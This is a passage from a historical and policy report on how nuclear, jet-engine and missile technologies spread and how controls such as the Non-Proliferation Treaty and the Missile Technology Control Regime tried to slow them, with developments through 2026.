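Alliances explain part of the pattern. The United States promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia that gave up nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions in Eastern Europe. Four countries on McNamara's list never built a bomb, and three of them, West Germany, Japan and Australia, had American protection. None of the four that built one had an American defence treaty. But the other country that did not build a bomb, Sweden, had no alliance, and Britain and France built bombs even though they were American allies.

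Sanctions did not stop Pakistan or North Korea from getting the bomb, but in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that the threat of sanctions kept other countries from starting weapons programmes. American laws of the late 1970s made that threat credible, and governments that depended on American trade and protection then stayed away from such programmes. Only isolated governments still went ahead, and they were the hardest to stop. Miller tests this argument on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, and on South Korea and Taiwan, which both gave up programmes under American pressure. It explains well why sanctions rarely worked once imposed, but the countries most exposed to them were often American allies too, so it is hard to separate the effect of the threat from the effect of American protection.

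In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman model the United States and the Soviet Union as colluding to stop other states, including their own allies, from getting the bomb. This fits the fact that the two superpowers drafted the treaty together in the middle of the Cold War. It fits Israel, India and Pakistan less well, since neither superpower was willing to do what was needed to stop them.

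Eliza Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) focuses on the suppliers of nuclear technology. When suppliers compete, a buyer can play them off against each other and get sensitive technology with fewer conditions. Great powers can restrain suppliers more easily when the great powers are not competing hard with one another. Gheorghe's explanation accounts for the generous exports of the 1950s and the tighter rules after 1974, though Khan's private network operated largely outside that market.

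Jacques Hymans doubts that outside pressure deserves most of the credit. In his 2012 work on failed weapons programmes, he counts seven dedicated projects that began before 1970, all of which succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of ten that began later, only three had succeeded by the time he wrote, and they took about 17 years. He blames rulers who interfered with their scientists and rewarded loyalty over competence. Libya fits this explanation closely, because it had bought the equipment and still could not use it.

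The same figures could support a case for export controls, because the slowdown began just as suppliers tightened their rules. But sanctions laws, the treaty and growing public condemnation of nuclear weapons date from the same years, so timing alone cannot show which mattered most. Individual cases are better evidence. Outside pressure clearly stopped the weapons programs in South Korea and Taiwan, while Libya's more likely failed because of poor management. In Sweden, the government's own choice was decisive. Denying countries technology probably delayed several programs by years, but it is hard to find one that this stopped by itself.

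### Iran since the strikes of June 2025

In 2015 Iran agreed to strict limits on enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60 percent. No other state without nuclear weapons has done so, according to the IAEA.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The attacks are thought to have destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. According to Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026), Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent shortly before the attacks, and the IAEA and Western governments believed most of it had survived. Some of it had been in a tunnel complex at Isfahan that seems to have escaped destruction.

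That stock held about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Enriching it took about 55,000 SWU, on the assumptions of the earlier example. The uranium stays enriched even if bombing destroys the centrifuges.

The strikes also ended most inspections. Iran refused access to the bombed sites, though it let inspectors into undamaged ones after a deal in September 2025. European governments triggered the return of United Nations sanctions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons grade* (2025). In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" because of threats and attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). On 28 February the United States and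 Israel attacked Iran again, beginning a wider war. President Donald Trump said the war's aim was to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon.

From then until November, inspectors worked only at the Bushehr power plant. The IAEA could no longer say where the enriched uranium was, or whether Iran had diverted any of it. It also did not know the exact location of a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran had declared just before the first strikes. In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council, over Chinese and Russian objections, according to Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*.

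Four Western governments told the board in November that a country cannot suspend its safeguards agreement on its own, as Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* reports. A day earlier, Iran, Russia and China had told the same meeting that full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats ended. Iran, which has already been bombed, argues that inspectors' information could help its enemies choose targets. Soviet leaders had the same worry about Baruch's survey in 1946.

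Satellites are a poor substitute for inspectors. In November the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, reported rapid construction at a fortified mountain site between Isfahan and Natanz. The institute thought the site might be for missiles but could not rule out a nuclear purpose, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

Iran's foreign ministry said in October that it was considering a Russian offer to take the 60 percent uranium. In November Iran's security chief insisted the uranium would not leave the country, as RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports. By early December the two sides had not settled the matter, and no inspector had verified the stock for about 18 months.

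### The treaty in 2026

The members review the treaty at a conference about every five years. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. WTOP News' *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that the chairman did not say who had blocked agreement. Mark Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) attributes the deadlock to Iran.

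Negotiators had already removed much of the substance to win support. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that they dropped a reference to Iran's non-compliance and all concern about North Korea's nuclear programme. They also cut a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting those countries' arsenals, which expired in February. The two countries hold about 90 percent of the world's nuclear warheads, so New START's expiry makes it harder for other members to believe the promise of disarmament.

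Members remain bound by the treaty when a review conference fails, and none left after the failures of 2015 and 2022. The split among the great powers may matter more. If Coe and Vaynman are right that the regime depends on collusion among those powers, it is weaker when Russia and China side with Iran against the IAEA's board. Gheorghe's argument also implies that great-power rivalry will make sensitive exports harder to restrain.

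Leaders of other countries have talked openly about building their own nuclear weapons. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that his country would quickly follow if Iran built a bomb. In 2023 Yoon Suk Yeol, then South Korea's president, raised the possibility of a South Korean bomb if the threat from North Korea grew. Neither country has left the treaty.

Iran may be the first country since North Korea to try to leave the treaty. A member of its parliament said on 4 October 2026 that withdrawal was on the agenda, according to Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?*. The Russian-language site Vestnik Kavkaza reported that in late November the head of the parliament's national security committee said bills were ready and needed only a decision by Iran's leadership. The foreign ministry said the leadership had made no such decision and that Iran would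 meet its obligations while it remained a member.

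## Jet engines

No treaty has restricted jet engines the way the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts nuclear weapons. Governments have instead relied on secrecy, export licences and the difficulty of building the engines. The results have varied widely. The Soviet Union copied a leading British engine within about two years of receiving it, while China, with far more outside help, spent decades trying to build a modern fighter engine.

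In a jet engine, a compressor squeezes the incoming air, fuel burns in it, and the hot gas spins a turbine that drives the compressor. The gas then rushes out of the back and pushes the aircraft forward. The turbine blades must withstand great heat while spinning at high speed, and they have been particularly hard to copy.

### Two inventions, a gift and the spoils of war

Frank Whittle, a young Royal Air Force officer, applied for a patent on a jet engine in January 1930. The Air Ministry saw little use for the idea and did not keep it secret. A few years later the German physicist Hans von Ohain developed his own design with backing from the aircraft maker Ernst Heinkel. Both men had test engines running in 1937. A von Ohain engine powered the first jet flight in August 1939, and a Whittle engine first flew in May 1941. Whittle's relations with the wartime aircraft ministry became so strained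 that his project nearly failed, according to Nahum (2002), in *World War to Cold War*.

In October 1941 Britain sent the United States one of Whittle's jet engines, drawings of a newer model and a few of his staff. General Electric already had experience with turbines, and with this help it built its own version. The first American jet flew a year later.

In 1945 the victors took what they could from Germany. The German Junkers 004 and BMW 003 engines were *axial*, meaning air flowed straight through rows of spinning blades. Whittle's engines were *centrifugal*, with a wheel that flung the air outwards. Axial engines are slimmer and can be more efficient, but Germany had been short of the metals needed to make them last. Britain and the United States shared the technical information they gathered, according to a 1947 notice in an aviation journal, *Trade Announcements*.

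The Soviet Union copied German engines and employed German specialists, as it did in rocketry. Its first two jet fighters, the MiG-9 and the Yak-15, flew on 24 April 1946. But these engines were weak. History of War's *Early Soviet Jet Fighter Development* puts the thrust of the British Nene, the leading engine of the time, at nearly 5,000 pounds, twice that of any German engine.

### The sale of the Nene

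Rolls-Royce designed and built the Nene in five months in 1944, according to Grace's Guide's *Rolls-Royce Engines*, and the American firm Pratt & Whitney later made it under licence. By the time of the Soviet sale, the engine was on Britain's "open list", so its performance details could be published, but exporting one still required a licence.

In the spring of 1946 Moscow ordered two Rolls-Royce engines, the Nene and the smaller Derwent, and asked for the right to build them. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair*, Moscow threatened that a refusal could harm relations and end British hopes of buying Soviet timber. Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, warned Prime Minister Clement Attlee that the Soviets might produce copies in as little as three to five years. The Air Ministry was less worried, because Rolls-Royce was confident of staying "several steps ahead" of any customer.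 Britain was also heavily in debt, and Attlee felt he had to approve the sale.

The British government tried to sell the engines while keeping secret how to make them. In July 1946 it classified the manufacturing rights to all jet engines as secret and refused to sell those rights to Moscow. It withheld the export licence for the engines for several months on security grounds, then gave way to Soviet pressure. According to the supply minister, George Strauss, in Hansard, the government gave permission for ten Nenes in September 1946 and for fifteen more in March 1947. Deliveries ended in January 1948, and two months later the government banned further exports of aircraft engines to the Soviet Union.

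Some later accounts say that the Soviets promised not to use the engines for military purposes. According to Hansard, A. R. W. Low, a junior supply minister, mentioned no such promise when he gave the Commons a detailed history of the sale in June 1953.

Sources also disagree about the number of engines. According to Hansard, Strauss told Parliament in 1951 that Britain had sold 25 Nenes and 30 Derwents, and Low repeated those figures. Flight International's report of Low's speech gave 35 Nenes, apparently by mistake, and some histories give 40. The ministers' figures are the most reliable because they add up to the total of 55 that the government had given since 1948.

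### How the Soviet Union copied the engines

Soviet engineers drew up plans of the Derwent and analysed its metals fairly quickly, but they struggled to replace Rolls-Royce's nickel-chromium alloy, which resisted *creep*, the slow stretching of metal under heat and load. The Soviet substitute withstood the heat but still crept. The first copy ran on 31 December 1947, but it burned fuel unevenly and cracked its combustion chambers. It passed its official 100-hour test in September 1948.

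Manufacturing it was harder still. About 30 percent of the turbine blades failed inspection, and workers had to adjust up to 40 percent of the early engines individually. In service the engine never came close to lasting 100 hours. But with practice, the factory cut the labour needed for each engine from 20,000 hours in 1947 to fewer than 5,000 by March 1949.

The Nene mattered more, because the designers of the MiG-15 had a fast swept-wing fighter but no good engine for it. The fighter's prototype first flew on 30 December 1947. By October 1949, 34 months after the first engine deliveries, the fighter had reached Soviet squadrons, and factories were making an almost exact copy of the Nene in quantity. This was slightly faster than even Bevin had feared.

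In Korea the MiG-15 was about 100 miles per hour faster in level flight than the American F-80C, and only the F-86 Sabre could match it. In 1951 the British government reported, according to Hansard, that captured engine parts were copies of the Nene and that Soviet engineers had increased the thrust of some of these engines. The US Air Force general Hoyt Vandenberg told a secret Senate hearing that year that the Soviet version was better than any American jet engine. American pilots still shot down more aircraft than they lost, perhaps because they had better training and command.

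### How much of Britain's lead the sale cost

According to Hansard, the supply minister, Duncan Sandys, said in 1953 that the sale had cut Britain's technical lead by about two years. Low said that officials had put the lead at about five years in 1946, and that by 1949 it had shrunk to three years or less for this type of engine.

Sandys and Low were Conservatives blaming a Labour government, and Labour members disputed the claim. One said in 1951 that the supply ministry's experts had thought the Soviets could learn nothing new from the engines. George Wigg, who opened the 1953 debate, suggested that without the Nene the Soviets might have developed captured German aircraft. Low asked why, in that case, they had used the Nene at all. The Nene had far greater thrust than the German engines, which supports Low's point, although the Soviets might have obtained a Nene elsewhere, since a French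 firm was building them under licence.

If the estimate is right, refusing the sale would have delayed the Soviets by about two years. The MiG-15 would not have reached Soviet squadrons with an engine of that quality until around late 1951, more than a year after the Korean War began. The Air Ministry was right that British firms would stay ahead, and by 1953 they were abandoning centrifugal engines, according to The Spectator. But better engines still in development did little to help the pilots who faced the MiG-15 in 1950.

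### The Anglo-American quarrel over the Comet

The next dispute was between Britain and the United States. In May 1952 Britain began the world's first jet airliner service with the de Havilland Comet, and the second version was to have Rolls-Royce Avon engines. The Avon was an axial engine, a type that Soviet bombers lacked, according to *We are not concerned who the buyer is* (Engel, 2000). Without axial engines, the bombers did not have the range and power to attack the continental United States. American officials feared that Communist agents would learn the Avon's secrets from a foreign airline with lax security.

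Sales to Communist countries were not at issue. The Western allies had a committee, CoCom, to coordinate restrictions on those, and Britain had no intention of selling Comets there. The quarrel was about sales to everyone else. A secret British paper in the History Commons archive accepted that uncontrolled sales of civil versions of military engines to airlines would be a security risk. Churchill's government therefore proposed several safeguards:

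- No Comet could fly to or over Communist territory.
- For an engine's first 18 months, British technicians would do all scheduled maintenance, on British territory.
- Maintenance staff abroad would undergo security screening.
- Spare engines would travel in British ships, and any kept in a foreign country would be stored in a building that the British owned and supervised.

Officials even considered chaining spare engines to the floor and giving the key to the embassy, but decided that this was excessive.

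The US government did not trust airlines to put security before profit. It also claimed a say under a 1949 agreement, because American help had gone into the Avon. British ministers thought their country could not afford to give up the sales. They also had some reason to doubt American motives, since no American jetliner was expected in service before 1957. John Elliott, the American diplomat in charge of the talks, admitted that his side was under pressure from its own aircraft industry.

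The British saw a similar weakness in the American position. The Pentagon planned to sell fighters with axial engines to European allies, and British analysts thought Soviet agents would almost inevitably get hold of engines sent to Italy or Denmark. Each government saw the danger of the other's exports more clearly than the danger of its own. Britain would have earned the money from the Comet while American cities faced much of the risk, so the two governments could disagree in good faith about how much the same leak mattered.

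In 1954 London decided to go ahead, but the Comet's failures made the decision moot. Comets broke up in flight in January and April that year, and investigators eventually traced the disasters to metal fatigue and cabin pressurisation. On May Day 1954 the Soviet Union flew large new bombers over Moscow with axial engines that looked more powerful than the Avon. Soviet engineers had developed these engines without a Comet, so American restrictions on the airliner could have delayed them little, if at all.

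The disagreements continued. In the early 1960s the British government authorised covert transfers of American-licensed equipment to complete its first aircraft sales to Communist China, according to Engel's later article *The Surly Bonds* (2005).

### China's attempts to build fighter engines

China's aviation industry began with Soviet help, building Soviet aircraft under cooperation agreements from 1950 to 1960. It also made the Soviet engine descended from the Nene. National Defense University's *Buy, Build, or Steal* describes how China lost access to newer aircraft after Moscow and Beijing fell out, then relied on modest improvements to 1950s designs and filled gaps by reverse engineering.

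In 1976 Britain sold China what it had refused the Soviet Union. Rolls-Royce supplied the rights and machinery to manufacture the Spey, a *turbofan*, in which some of the air bypasses the hot core. Observers expected Chinese production to start in about ten years, according to *Powering Proliferation* by Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues. The production line did not turn out homegrown engines until 2013, and did so with Rolls-Royce's support.

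Western governments restricted arms sales to China after the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, although Britain interpreted the embargo loosely and kept exporting Spey engines for a time. China turned to Russia, whose engine industry badly needed money. Russia licensed China to build the Su-27 fighter, supplied whole assembly lines and sent engineers to work in Chinese factories. China copied technology from the aircraft without Russian permission and used it in its own engine, the WS-10.

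China still kept buying Russian engines. Its purchases of one model, the AL-31F, rose from four in 2001 to 45 a year by 2011. Sales representatives once said that some buyers took two spare engines with each aircraft, while the richest took eight. According to Breaking Defense (2023), this implied that China had chosen eight. In 2016 China merged its engine makers into one state corporation, AECC, with 96,000 employees and $7.5 billion in capital.

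China also tried to get the technology by spying. An American court convicted Xiaoqing Zheng for his part in stealing secrets about turbine seals, and a Chinese intelligence officer, Xu Yanjun, recruited Western aerospace experts to supply data and speak to Chinese engineers. Holderness and colleagues found that China had still not turned stolen information into a successful engine industry. When they wrote, Chinese engines lasted at best a quarter as long as Western ones.

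The Chinese engine closest to the frontier is the WS-15, intended for the J-20 stealth fighter. Development began in the late 1990s, and the engine first flew on a J-20 in 2022. In 2023 an AECC official called it ready for mass production, according to *Chinese WS-15 engine prepared for mass production*, by Kadidal and Narayanan for the defence publisher Janes. Observers did not see upgraded J-20s testing the engine until September 2025, and reports of series production followed in December, according to the EurAsian Times.

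On 24 January 2026 the manufacturer released pictures of a J-20A in the yellow primer typical of newly built aircraft, with exhausts that matched the WS-15 engine, according to Army Recognition's *China’s J-20A stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines*. The defence commentary site 19FortyFive described production as limited, with wider deployment expected during 2026 and 2027.

Press estimates, such as those in VietNamNet's *Tiêm kích J-20A lột xác kinh điển thách thức mọi đối thủ*, put the WS-15's maximum thrust at 180 to 185 kilonewtons, compared with 156 for the American F-22's engine. If they are right, China has surpassed that engine's thrust about twenty years after the F-22 entered service. But thrust is easier to demonstrate than durability, and according to The War Zone's *Our Best Look Yet At China’s J-20A Fighter With WS-15 Engines*, the WS-15's fuel efficiency, maintenance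 needs and time between overhauls are still open questions.

### Why modern engines were harder to copy

The Nene was simple by later standards, with a one-stage compressor, nine combustion chambers and a one-stage turbine. Soviet engineers were well prepared to copy it. They had 25 engines to take apart and run, along with spares, and they had already built German engines and worked on designs of their own. They could also accept an engine that wore out quickly, because it could still power a formidable fighter.

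Modern turbine blades show how much harder copying has become. Metal normally solidifies as many small crystals, and in extreme heat it tends to stretch and crack where the crystals meet. Engine makers therefore cast some blades as single crystals. A rival can cut up a blade and measure what it is made of, but that does not reveal how the foundry controlled the metal's cooling or how many blades it scrapped.

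The machines that shape the parts are another obstacle. Chinese firms could make every engine component at home, but Holderness and colleagues found that they did so on Western machines and still imported the most complex machine tools from countries such as Germany, Japan and Italy. These tools might have been a chokepoint, but suppliers kept selling them.

Testing and inspection matter because a modern fighter engine has to be extremely reliable. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) points out that a 0.1 percent chance of failure would be unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. Engineers learn which small flaws matter by running engines for long periods and seeing them fail repeatedly, and those failures can't be seen in a finished engine. David Markov, an American defence analyst quoted by Holderness and colleagues, said many Chinese engineers lacked the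 know-how that comes from apprenticeships and decades of specialised work. Bomb designers describe their work in similar terms.

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. It contrasts China's difficulty in matching American fighters with Imperial Germany's success in building a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. China's record with engines supports the claim that imitation has become harder. The stronger claim, that imitation saves nothing, is more doubtful, because China gained tools and know-how from licensed production, and nobody knows how long the WS-15 would have taken without them.

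Export controls explain only part of China's delay, since Britain and Russia both sold it engine technology. Access to Russian engines may even have slowed the Chinese industry by making a domestic replacement less urgent. In a 2017 report, Chinese analysts blamed their country's strategy of imitating foreign engines instead of gradually building its own expertise.

American policy came to focus on manufacturing knowledge, even in dealings with allies. In July 1976 President Gerald Ford's senior advisers supported licensing a joint engine project with West Germany and Italy, but only with strict limits on the technology those partners received. The partners would also need American approval before adding new technology to advanced versions of the engine (Connor 1976, *Approval of an International Jet Engine Cooperative Arrangement*).

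In 1991 the US National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Commercial Aircraft and Jet Engines* proposed ending national-security controls on exports of finished commercial aircraft and their engines. It argued that the critical technology lay in design, materials and manufacturing, and that selling an engine did not transfer it. British ministers had relied on much the same distinction in 1946, when they sold the Nene engine to the Soviet Union but withheld the manufacturing rights. That approach failed because Soviet engineers could work out enough of the missing knowledge to build the engine themselves.

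## Rockets and ballistic missiles

The Allies took both jet engines and rockets from Germany in 1945, and rocket technology later spread much further. A ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first minutes of flight and coasts the rest of the way. Its engine has to work only once, so a state can build a useful missile without the long-lasting parts that delayed China's fighter engines. The Soviet Union copied a German missile and supplied later models to its allies. One of them, Egypt, passed some to North Korea, which sold its own versions to Iran and Pakistan. In 1987 seven industrial countries tried to slow this trade by agreeing on what they would not export.

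### From the V-2 to the Scud

The German army's V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, carried about a tonne of explosive some 320 km. Wernher von Braun led its development on the Baltic coast. Concentration camp prisoners assembled it in tunnels in central Germany, and thousands of them died.

American troops captured the tunnels in April 1945 but had to hand the area over to the Soviet Union that summer. Before leaving, they removed parts for about 100 missiles. The United States also recruited von Braun and more than 100 of his colleagues, who later designed missiles for the US Army.

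The Soviet Union got what was left, which included the factory and many lower-ranking engineers. In October 1946 it rounded up German specialists from several industries and sent them east with their families. Soviet engineers under Sergei Korolev launched V-2s a year later, and in October 1948 they flew a copy built in Soviet factories. The Americans had taken the best people and much of the hardware, but this could have delayed the Soviet copy by a few years at most.

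Soviet officials kept many of the German rocket engineers on an island in a lake, asked them for design studies and told them little about Soviet work. By the time the engineers went home in the 1950s, most of what they knew was out of date.

Soviet designers improved on the V-2 with the missile NATO called the Scud, which entered service in 1955 and had roughly the V-2's range at less than half its weight. Its propellants could stay in the tanks, so crews could move it fueled and fire it at short notice. The Soviet Union supplied a later model, the Scud-B, to Egypt, Syria, Libya and Iraq, among others.

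### Qian Xuesen

The United States also lost rocket expertise by trying to protect it. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese engineer who arrived as a student in 1935, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1945 the American military sent him to Germany to question captured rocket engineers, including von Braun.

He applied for American citizenship in 1949. In 1950 the government withdrew his security clearance, alleging that he had belonged to the Communist Party, which he denied. Unable to continue his work, he tried to leave for China, and customs officers seized his papers. Immigration officials wanted to deport him as a communist, while other officials wanted to keep him in the country because of what he knew. He spent five years under surveillance in California. In 1955 the government deported him while negotiating the release of Americans held in China.

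Within about a year Qian was running China's new missile research academy. China launched a copy of a Soviet missile in 1960, and in 1966 it fired a missile of its own design with a live nuclear warhead. Dan Kimball, a former Secretary of the Navy, later called Qian's deportation the stupidest thing the United States had ever done.

Nobody can say how many years Qian saved China, because the Soviet Union also supplied missiles, drawings and advisers until 1960. The five-year wait had made any American secrets he knew less valuable, but he could still organise a programme and train engineers. The United States had driven out an engineer who wanted to stay, whereas Britain had tried to stop its artisans from leaving.

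### Egypt, North Korea and their customers

By most accounts, Egypt gave North Korea a few Scud-Bs between 1976 and 1981, after breaking with Moscow. North Korea had sent pilots to help Egypt in its 1973 war with Israel. North Korean engineers took the missiles apart and test-flew their own version in 1984. Some missile experts doubt that they could have copied the Scud-B so quickly without Soviet parts or advice.

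In 1987 and 1988 North Korea sold Iran around 100 of these missiles for its war with Iraq. It later developed the Nodong, which could fly more than 1,000 km, and sold it to Iran and Pakistan, which each tested their own version in 1998. At the time, Pakistan was also the base of Khan's centrifuge network.

The Soviet Union lost control of the Scud once a customer was willing to pass it on. North Korea and Iran then became suppliers themselves. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* (2021) notes that Iran has supplied Syria with equipment for producing missiles.

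### The Missile Technology Control Regime

The United States also helped spread rocketry. It assisted research and space rocket programmes in India, Brazil and Pakistan in the 1950s and 1960s, according to *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a brief arguing for looser controls from CSIS, a Washington think tank. American officials grew more worried between 1978 and 1980, when South Korea, Taiwan and Libya tested missiles and India launched a space rocket. Taiwan's missile allegedly used American technology obtained through Israel.

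In November 1982 President Ronald Reagan made it American policy to hinder the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. His officials opened talks with the other G7 countries, and on 16 April 1987 the seven announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). It now has 35 members, including Russia since 1995 and India since 2016.

The Missile Technology Control Regime is an informal arrangement among suppliers, not a treaty. Members apply shared guidelines through their own export laws, and the regime has no penalties for a member that ignores the guidelines. But American law requires sanctions, usually lasting two years, on some foreign firms and governments that export controlled items.

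Members divide exports into two categories. Category I covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, along with major parts such as rocket stages. Under the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer*, governments apply "a strong presumption to deny" these exports and may not export factories for making them. Category II covers items such as propellants, engines and navigation equipment, many of which have civilian uses, and governments judge these case by case. If an item could help deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, the buyer's government must promise not to copy it or resell it without permission. Egypt gave North Korea the kind of missile that such a promise is meant to keep from third countries.

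Members also agreed on a "no undercut" policy. If one member refuses to export an item, the others should refuse too, so that no firm profits from another country's refusal. The policy is only a political promise, because the guidelines leave every export to the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the government concerned.

The limits of 500 kg and 300 km came from an American defence working group in June 1983. A specialist at the Livermore weapons laboratory estimated that the lightest nuclear payload a new nuclear state was likely to develop would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kg. The group based the range limit on Korea, the smallest region where it expected such missiles to appear. A commander there would want to keep launchers well behind the border and still hit targets far beyond it. The V-2 would have exceeded the threshold, and in 1987 the Scud was the only widely sold missile that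 did.

In 1993 the members extended the controls to missiles of any size intended for chemical or biological weapons. Officials then had to judge a buyer's intentions as well as a missile's performance, and intentions are harder to judge.

### Payload against range

A missile with a lighter payload flies further. Its speed when the fuel runs out depends on how much lighter the rocket has become:

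speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch / mass when the fuel is gone)

Gravity and air resistance reduce this speed. A short-range missile's maximum range is roughly the remaining speed squared, divided by the acceleration of gravity (9.81 metres per second squared).

Take an invented rocket close in size to a Scud. It holds 3,800 kg of propellant, weighs 1,100 kg empty and has an exhaust speed of 2,200 metres per second, and it loses 550 metres per second to gravity and air. With a payload of 1,000 kg, it weighs 5,900 kg at launch and 2,100 kg when the fuel is gone. It gains about 2,270 metres per second, keeps about 1,720 and flies some 300 km. The same rocket goes much further with less on board:

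| Payload | Approximate range |
|---:|---:|
| 1,000 kg | 300 km |
| 500 kg | 460 km |
| 250 kg | 585 km |

A seller could therefore describe a missile as carrying a tonne for 280 km, just under the 300 km limit, although it would fly well past that limit with half the load. Iraq used the same trade-off in the 1980s when it fitted Scuds with lighter warheads and more propellant, which roughly doubled their range and brought Tehran within reach.

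The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) closes this loophole on paper. Governments must consider how payload and range can be traded off against each other. They must also measure range with full tanks and on the trajectory that carries the rocket farthest, whatever limits the operator promises to observe.

### Why a space launcher looks like a missile

A rocket that puts satellites into orbit needs much the same engines, stages and guidance as a long-range missile. The Soviet rocket that launched Sputnik in 1957 was an intercontinental missile. India did the reverse and used the first stage of its satellite launcher in its Agni missile.

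Space launchers differ from ballistic missiles in some ways. A warhead needs a heat shield to survive its fall through the atmosphere, and some launchers burn supercold liquids that crews must load shortly before firing, which makes them poor weapons. But a country that builds such a launcher learns how to separate stages and steer a large rocket. Members therefore list space launchers in the same entry as ballistic missiles. The guidelines exempt space programmes only if they "could not contribute" to delivering weapons of mass destruction, a condition that few launchers can meet.

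India's experience shows how missile controls can delay a civilian space programme. In 1992 the United States imposed sanctions over Russia's sale to India of rocket engines that use supercold fuel, along with the technology to make them, although such an engine is badly suited to a missile. Russia then sold India the engines without the technology. India first put a satellite into orbit using its own version in January 2014, more than twenty years after the sanctions, though technical difficulties caused some of the delay.

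### The record

The regime's best-known success was helping to stop Condor II, a missile with a planned range of about 1,000 km that Argentina, Egypt and Iraq were developing together. They depended on European firms for much of the technology, so Western governments could obstruct the project by pressuring those firms. All three countries eventually abandoned it. The Arms Control Association also credits the regime with helping to end or shelve missile or space launcher programmes in Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan, and with hampering those of Libya and Syria.

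In most of these cases, other factors helped export controls work. Argentina was short of money and wanted better relations with Washington. Iraq lost the Gulf War, and South Africa was giving up its nuclear weapons. Membership was also an incentive, since the United States generally required new members to give up missiles above the threshold unless they were recognised nuclear-weapon states. Poland and the Czech Republic destroyed theirs partly to improve their chances of joining. Even CSIS, which wants to loosen the controls, accepts that they raised costs, slowed programmes and in a few cases helped to reverse them. It attributes this to the strong position of Western suppliers at the time.

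The regime's members could deny North Korea and Iran Western components but could not stop the two countries from trading with each other. Neither country has joined the regime, and North Korea had flown its copy of the Scud three years before the regime began. India and Pakistan also built missiles with ranges above 1,000 km, each with some foreign help.

China falls between these cases. It was a main contributor to Pakistan's missiles, but under American pressure it promised in 2000 not to help other countries build nuclear-capable ones, and it published a list of controlled exports in 2002. It applied to join the regime in 2004, but members refused because Chinese firms were still supplying sensitive technology to countries such as North Korea. According to the Arms Control Association, China no longer sold complete missile systems by 2021.

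Suppliers have little influence over a country that can already build its own missiles, so members also tried to make missile programmes more open. Under the Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, about 140 states promise to give notice before they launch missiles or space rockets. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan do not take part, according to Eurasia Review's *More Than 40 Countries Urge 24-Hour Notice Before Ballistic Missile Tests*. In August 2026, after China had tested a submarine-launched missile with only a few hours' warning, more than 40 countries asked for at least a day's notice, but China rejected the request.

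### How the United States loosened its own rules

The United States, the regime's founder, has done much of the recent loosening. Starting in 2017, it asked the other members to relax the controls on certain drones. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) describes several rounds of revisions to the proposal. Changes to the shared rules need every member's consent, but in July 2020 the Trump administration acted without it. It announced that it would treat a selected group of large drones that flew no faster than 800 km per hour as Category II. This removed the presumption of denial for the Predator and Reaper, two American military drones, but left the shared rules unchanged.

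The State Department official in charge of non-proliferation, Ford (2020), defended this in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* as a responsible way of applying the presumption of denial. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, had warned in 2018 that an exception for drones could later justify one for conventionally armed missiles, since armies were increasingly using those too.

President Joe Biden took that step on 3 January 2025, allowing more flexibility on Category I missiles, drones and space launchers for "certain partners with strong export control systems," according to CSIS's *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform*. He kept a general policy against helping countries outside the regime acquire Category I military missiles, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports*. Analysts disagree about whether he changed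 the ban on exporting factories. CSIS thinks the ban stayed in place. The United States Studies Centre, in *US MTCR reform and its implications for Australian industry and defence* (2025), thinks it now covers only complete plants that can make a whole system independently. The centre lists American approvals of Tomahawk cruise missile exports to Japan, Australia and the Netherlands as signs of the new approach.

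In September 2025 the second Trump administration went further and began reviewing drone exports like those of manned fighter aircraft, which the regime does not cover. The Jerusalem Post reported that this made it possible for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reaper-type drones.

More changes may follow. In August 2026 a White House defence industry strategy left room for further easing of missile technology exports to close allies, according to the Russian news agency RIA Novosti. That autumn the State Department finished a 90-day overhaul of its arms export rules. The official in charge was due to work next on how the United States applies the missile regime, according to ExecutiveGov's *ITAR Sprint Advances General License, Faster Reviews*.

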